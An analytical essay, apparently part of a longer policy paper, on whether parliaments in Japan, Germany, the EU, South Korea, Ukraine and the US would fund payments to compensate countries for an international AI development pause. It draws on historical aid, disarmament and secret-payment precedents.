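Japanese support for aid to China faded as China grew stronger. Japan froze most grants in 1995 because of Chinese nuclear tests, and politicians in the ruling party later complained about helping a country that was expanding its military and giving aid of its own. General grants ended in 2006 and new loans in 2007, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On a visit to China in October 2018, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe announced the end of the remaining aid and said the two countries would now cooperate as equal partners. The last projects finished in March 2022, according to JICA's *Ending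 of ODA Projects in China* (2022).

Japan's parliament, the Diet, seldom had to vote specifically on loans to China, because the cabinet agreed each loan with Beijing and a state lender supplied the money. A large grant would have to be in the budget. The lower house can pass a budget even if the upper house objects, so a determined prime minister could probably get the grant approved. But a prime minister seems to have little reason to try at the moment. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, and China responded by advising its citizens not to travel to Japan.

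### Germany's argument over loans

Germany's aid to China was smaller than it looked. Chinascope, which summarises Chinese-language news, puts it at €628 million in 2017. The development ministry's technical cooperation with China cost only €11.2 million that year, according to a Deutscher Bundestag paper. Much of the rest probably cost the federal budget little or nothing. Stephan Stracke (2024), a conservative member of parliament, explained in a circular that Germany's aid figures include market-rate loans from the state development bank, KfW, and the cost of university places for students from developing countries.

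This distinction did little to calm critics. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Zinssubventionierte Darlehen der KfW an die Volksrepublik China* (2018), the Free Democrats (FDP), a small pro-business party, questioned the government about KfW's loans. The tabloid *Bild* called the aid "pure insanity", and an FDP spokesman complained that Germany was helping China to overtake it in technology. The FDP also wanted the World Bank to stop lending to China, but the parliament's development committee rejected its motion in April 2021, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag Committee* (2021).

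That December the FDP joined the government. In an inquiry a year later, members of parliament asked how much aid had gone to China each year since 2010 and whether the loans were cheaper than market rates (Deutscher Bundestag, 2022). In September 2023 Germany told Beijing that KfW would stop lending from 2024, even for climate projects, because China is a large economy with enough money, according to Table.Media's *KfW stops loans for projects in China* (2023).

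If German politicians would not defend loans that China was repaying, they would struggle to defend a grant. A grant would also come at a bad time. According to Das Parlament, the development ministry's budget fell by almost €1 billion in 2025, and the far-right AfD, now the second-largest party in parliament, wanted deeper cuts. The Greens called the cuts irresponsible, DW reported, but they were worried about people in poor countries, whom a payment to Beijing would not help.

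### How the European Union approves money

The European Union could share the cost among 27 countries, but more governments could then block the payments. The table shows the main decisions.

| Decision | Governments needed | European Parliament | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-year budget | All 27 | Majority of all members | Any government, or Parliament |
| Yearly budget | Qualified majority | Majority | A large minority of governments, or Parliament |
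| Agreement with major costs for the EU budget | Usually a qualified majority | Majority | A large minority of governments, or Parliament |
| Agreement made purely as foreign and security policy | All 27 | No vote | Any government |

A qualified majority means 15 governments representing 65% of the EU's population. The current seven-year budget, which runs through 2027, gives about €79.5 billion to the main fund for countries outside the EU. The $10 billion would take roughly a tenth of that, so governments would probably have to enlarge the fund or cut aid elsewhere.

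A single government can significantly delay joint funding. In December 2023, Hungary vetoed €50 billion in EU aid for Ukraine that the other 26 member governments supported, then dropped its veto seven weeks later. The others had prepared to pay without Hungary, and governments that wanted to fund an AI pause could also prepare to pay without a holdout.

The European Parliament is also willing to stop a deal with China. The EU and China agreed on an investment treaty in December 2020. In March 2021 China sanctioned several members of the Parliament in a dispute over Xinjiang, and in May the Parliament voted 599 to 30 to freeze its work on the treaty. China lifted those sanctions in 2025, but the treaty has still not come into force. It stalled even though European companies wanted it, so a payment that benefited none of them would be more vulnerable.

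### What the allies paid to secure Russian weapons

Allied parliaments have paid for a rival's disarmament before. At their June 2002 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the G7 countries and Russia launched the Global Partnership to secure and destroy weapons, mainly in Russia. It aimed to raise up to $20 billion over ten years, and the United States promised half.

The other half was harder to raise. Germany pledged up to $1.5 billion, and Italy and the EU pledged €1 billion each. Britain, France, Canada and Japan offered smaller amounts, which brought the allied total to only about $6 billion. Russia, the main recipient, promised $2 billion itself.

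Spending started slowly because of disputes over taxes and who would be liable for a nuclear accident. Italy signed a €360 million agreement to dismantle Russian submarines in November 2003, but its parliament did not approve it until mid-2005. Germany later helped build plants for destroying chemical weapons and a storage site for old submarine reactors, and Japan helped scrap submarines near Vladivostok, across the sea from its own coast.

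Like Nunn-Lugar's, these projects were fairly easy to defend at home. They were also cheap. Germany's pledge, the largest after America's, was $150 million a year. If the allies split $10 billion for China in the same proportions, Germany would owe about $2.5 billion and Japan a little over $300 million. Allied governments probably wouldn't pay China on this scale unless they feared AI as much as Japan and South Korea feared North Korea, and none has said it does.

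### South Korea's secret payment to the North

A government that expects its parliament to refuse funding might be tempted to pay in secret. South Korea secretly paid North Korea in 2000 to help bring about the first summit between their leaders.

South Korean President Kim Dae-jung wanted to end decades of hostility with North Korea through trade and aid, an approach he called the Sunshine Policy. The Hyundai business group was already paying North Korea for the right to run tours to Mount Kumgang. It had promised $942 million by 2005, regardless of how many tourists came (Son 2004, *South Korean Identities in Strategies of Engagement with North Korea*). The arrangement made little commercial sense, but it gave Hyundai contacts in Pyongyang that the government lacked.

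Shortly before the summit of 13–15 June 2000, Hyundai sent North Korea $450 million in cash and agreed to build a stadium worth $50 million. Most of the cash came from loans by a state-owned bank, and most of it went through Macao. The summit went ahead, and Kim Dae-jung won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

The secret lasted a little over two years. In October 2002 Park Jie-won, Kim's chief of staff, told the National Assembly that nobody in South Korea had sent North Korea any money for the summit. But government auditors had found about $200 million in unreported transfers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Summit scandal rocks S. Korea*. Just before leaving office in February 2003, Kim admitted that his government had helped Hyundai send the money. He said most of it was for business rights, but that the government had promised $100 million of it in connection with the summit.

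The opposition then passed a law creating a special prosecutor. Kim's successor and ally, Roh Moo-hyun, let the inquiry go ahead, although he could have vetoed the law and North Korea was threatening to freeze relations if anyone investigated. The parties then began negotiating over the inquiry's length and scope, as The Washington Times (2003) reported. They agreed that official reports would not name the North Korean company that had received the money.

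In June the prosecutor, Song Doo-hwan, concluded that about $100 million was related to the summit and called it "politically motivated government aid". He indicted eight people, mostly for fairly minor offences such as sending money north without approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *8 Indicted in South Korea Probe*. One of the eight, Hyundai Asan chairman Chung Mong-hun, killed himself on 4 August.

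Prosecutors never charged Kim, but in September a Seoul court convicted six men, including his former intelligence chief and his economic adviser, and suspended all their sentences. The judges accepted that the money was closely related to the summit but ruled that this did not excuse sending it illegally, according to the Taipei Times (2003). In December Park was sentenced to 12 years in prison for the transfer and for taking $12.5 million in bribes, The Washington Times (2003) reported. Higher courts later cleared him of the main bribery charge, and in 2020 he became head of South Korea's intelligence agency.

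### Whether secrecy made the payment easier

Kim got his summit by keeping the payment secret, because the opposition was the largest party in the Assembly and would almost certainly have refused to fund it. Engagement also survived the scandal at first. Roh's government opened a joint industrial park at Kaesong in 2004 and held a second summit in 2007.

But the scandal made it much easier to describe the whole policy as bribery. It also damaged relations among the people who supported engagement. The Korea Times (2007) reported that Kim was still complaining in 2007 about the inquiry and about Roh's decision to leave their party. The inquiry was probably not the main cause of the party's split in September 2003, which the Los Angeles Times (2003) attributed to disagreements over political reform.

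The next two presidents, both conservatives, suspended the major joint projects (Straub 2018, *Salvaging the Sunshine Policy*). North Korea's nuclear tests gave them a better reason than the old scandal. *Limits of engagement?*, a study of South Korean opinion from 1995 to 2013, argues that friendly government messages can improve views of an adversary, but major events that contradict those messages weaken their effect.

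In December 2005 the Assembly passed a law giving itself a vote on agreements with North Korea that impose a financial burden. NK Brief's *ROK Law Regarding the Expansion of Inter-Korean Relations* (2005) presents the law as support for closer relations rather than a punishment for the secret transfer. The law still made payments harder to arrange quietly. In 2018 President Moon Jae-in asked the Assembly to approve his first summit declaration with North Korea, but the request stalled. His government then argued that a second agreement needed no vote because it created no financial burden, according to Asia News Network's *Moon rejects opposition to deal with North*.

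Lee Hwa-young, a former vice governor of Gyeonggi Province, is serving seven years and eight months for bribery, illicit political funds and his part in a smaller secret payment, $3.94 million sent to North Korea in 2019 and 2020 (The Korea Times, *Ex-vice Gyeonggi governor found guilty of perjury over claims of 'drinking party'*, 2026). In 2024 prosecutors also indicted his former boss, Lee Jae-myung, who denied wrongdoing and is now president. Courts suspended his trial when he took office, according to NK Insider's *Illegal transfer of funds to North Korea and forcible repatriation of defectors*, a commentary critical of the president.

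Six years after the money was transferred, the country is still arguing about who arranged it. Last month the Assembly ordered an investigation into whether prosecutors had fabricated cases against President Lee and others. It covers 12 cases, six of them involving Lee (Yi, 2026, *Special counsel bill deepens partisan rift over impact on Lee's suspended trials*). Lee himself appointed the special counsel on 30 November from candidates nominated by his own party and a smaller one, which the opposition calls a conflict of interest (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lee appoints ruling party-backed lawyer as special counsel*).

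A government that secretly pays for a single event, such as a summit, can delay the political damage until after it has the benefit. An AI pause would have to last for years, so the payments would probably become public while the government was still making them. The rival could also threaten to reveal them. If the rival cheated, the government would find it hard to withhold a payment without explaining what it had stopped.

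Some concessions do stay secret for a long time. In 1962 President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey to help end the Cuban missile crisis, and American officials denied the bargain for years. But Kennedy could order the removal himself, without a bank loan or a new budget line that auditors could find.

### What China has accepted before

Beijing might turn down money that looks like a price for obedience. The Communist Party teaches that foreign powers humiliated China for a century, partly by forcing unequal treaties on it. Chinese nationalists could easily compare a grant from Washington for giving up an important technology with those treaties. In 1976, China refused foreign help out of pride, even though the Tangshan earthquake had killed hundreds of thousands of people.

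China has usually been more flexible when it could describe the money in its own way. Japan could call its loans aid, while Chinese leaders could see them as a fair return for giving up reparations. The ozone fund paid China under a rule that covered all developing countries, so China could treat the money as an entitlement.

China has also accepted foreign money to cut emissions. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that began issuing carbon credits in 2005, European and Japanese companies bought more credits from China than from any other country. Some of these credits came from chemical plants that destroyed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making refrigerants. The credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas, and some plants appeared to make extra refrigerant to have more gas to destroy. The EU stopped accepting those credits in 2013.

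Paying China to keep data centres idle could create the same incentive, since China might build more of them to collect more money. Basing payments on the data centres that existed before negotiations began would reduce this problem.

China is now less interested in receiving money than in keeping its status as a developing country. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, the chief American negotiator, Todd Stern, said he did not expect American public money to go to China. China's vice foreign minister, He Yafei, was angry but said China did not expect any. China still insisted that rich countries had a duty to pay developing ones. At the 2024 climate conference, China said it had provided and mobilised about $24 billion for other developing countries since 2016, but called this voluntary. In September 2025 it said it would no longer seek new special treatment in World Trade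 Organization negotiations, though it still called itself a developing country.

Beijing would therefore probably prefer a purchase, a tariff cut or a general rule to a grant that named China. It might also want to pay into something itself, such as a fund for poorer countries, so that it appeared as a partner. Congress, by contrast, would want conditions that named China and regular statements that Beijing had obeyed them. Some of those statements could cover inspections of both countries' data centres, which would be less humiliating for Beijing than a report on China alone.

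### How Ukraine's parliament bargained over nuclear weapons

A recipient's legislature can also ask for more, as Ukraine's did after the country promised to give up its roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads. On 18 November 1993 the parliament, the Rada, approved the START I arms treaty by 254 votes to 9, but attached conditions that removed almost all of its substance.

The Supreme Rada of Ukraine (1993) declared that Ukraine owned the nuclear weapons and had to eliminate only 36% of the launchers and 42% of the warheads. It would complete ratification of the arms treaty only after receiving security guarantees, enough foreign aid and compensation for the nuclear material. It also wanted payment for the battlefield weapons that Russia had removed in 1992. Ukrainian officials estimated that dismantling the whole arsenal would cost $2.8 billion, while the United States was offering $175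 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ukraine OKs Nuclear Arms Treaty but Limits Its Scope* (1993).

President Leonid Kravchuk had asked the Rada to cover all the missiles, and President Clinton called him to complain. Eight weeks later, the three presidents signed a deal in Moscow. Russia would supply Ukraine with nuclear fuel to compensate for the uranium in the strategic warheads, and the United States promised at least $175 million for dismantling. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011) describes how the warheads and fuel moved at the same time, so that neither country had to trust the other for long. The United States also advanced Russia $60 million from the uranium purchase so it could start.

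The published text left out the payment for the battlefield weapons because Russia feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. President Boris Yeltsin promised it in a private letter instead. In February 1994 the two governments agreed to write off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt. This secret caused much less trouble than South Korea's, probably because Russia paid no cash and had little hope of collecting the debt.

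The Rada then approved the treaty again, without the conditions, by 260 votes to 3. That November it voted 301 to 8 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but still described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons. Diplomats addressed the contradiction with a covering note stating that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear state.

It is hard to say how much the Rada raised the price. The American minimum of $175 million did not change, and Ukrainian diplomats had already asked for compensation for the battlefield weapons three months before the vote. But the resolution showed that the request had broad support, and by March 1994 the United States was planning $700 million in total aid. Sherman Garnett, a former Pentagon official whose 1995 article Kimball later republished, thought Ukraine's government had always seen the weapons as bargaining chips. In his account, outsiders underestimated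 the government's willingness to disarm because of the Rada's resistance and the government's own posturing.

Ukraine wanted binding security guarantees but received only "assurances", which Russia later broke. American officials had refused to offer a treaty because they did not want to submit one to the Senate. Chinese negotiators know this history and would notice if an American president avoided Congress in the same way.

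China's legislature could hardly play the role the Rada did, because everyone knows the Communist Party controls it. Chinese officials might cite resistance from the army or AI companies, but American negotiators would find that harder to verify than a public vote. A refusal by the US Congress would be much more credible.

### Paying the United States

The United States leads in AI and its president does not want a pause, so it may be the country that needs compensation. The earlier inequality also applies to payments to the United States. Suppose American leaders think a pause would cost their country $120 billion a year and give it safety worth $70 billion a year. They would then need at least $50 billion a year to agree. If China gained $80 billion a year overall, it could afford to pay that.

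A payment between the United States and China cannot help if both expect to lose from a pause. If the United States needed 50 to join and China needed 30, other countries would have to provide the full 80, because anything one gave the other would add to the giver's loss.

Other governments have paid the United States for security before, covering about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War. Japan's government needed a small opposition party's support to raise taxes for its largest contribution, $9 billion, and trimmed its own defence budget in return for that support. Congress had to approve spending the foreign money after it arrived, so even a payment to the United States would still require a vote in Congress.

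South Korea shows how a foreign parliament can delay this kind of payment. In 2025 it promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Its constitution requires the Assembly's consent to treaties that impose a significant financial burden, according to The Asia Business Daily. The newspaper's *Fundamentally Different from Treaties and Laws* reports that the opposition wanted a ratification vote, but the ruling party planned a special law instead. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise tariffs again because the Assembly had not yet passed the law.

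China could make similar offers, such as buying more American goods, guaranteeing supplies of rare earths, or building factories in states that lose AI investment. Farmers and manufacturers might then lobby Congress for a pause. Cash would be harder for Congress to accept. American companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, so a $10 billion payment would cover little of their loss, and opponents would say Beijing was paying the United States to give up its lead.
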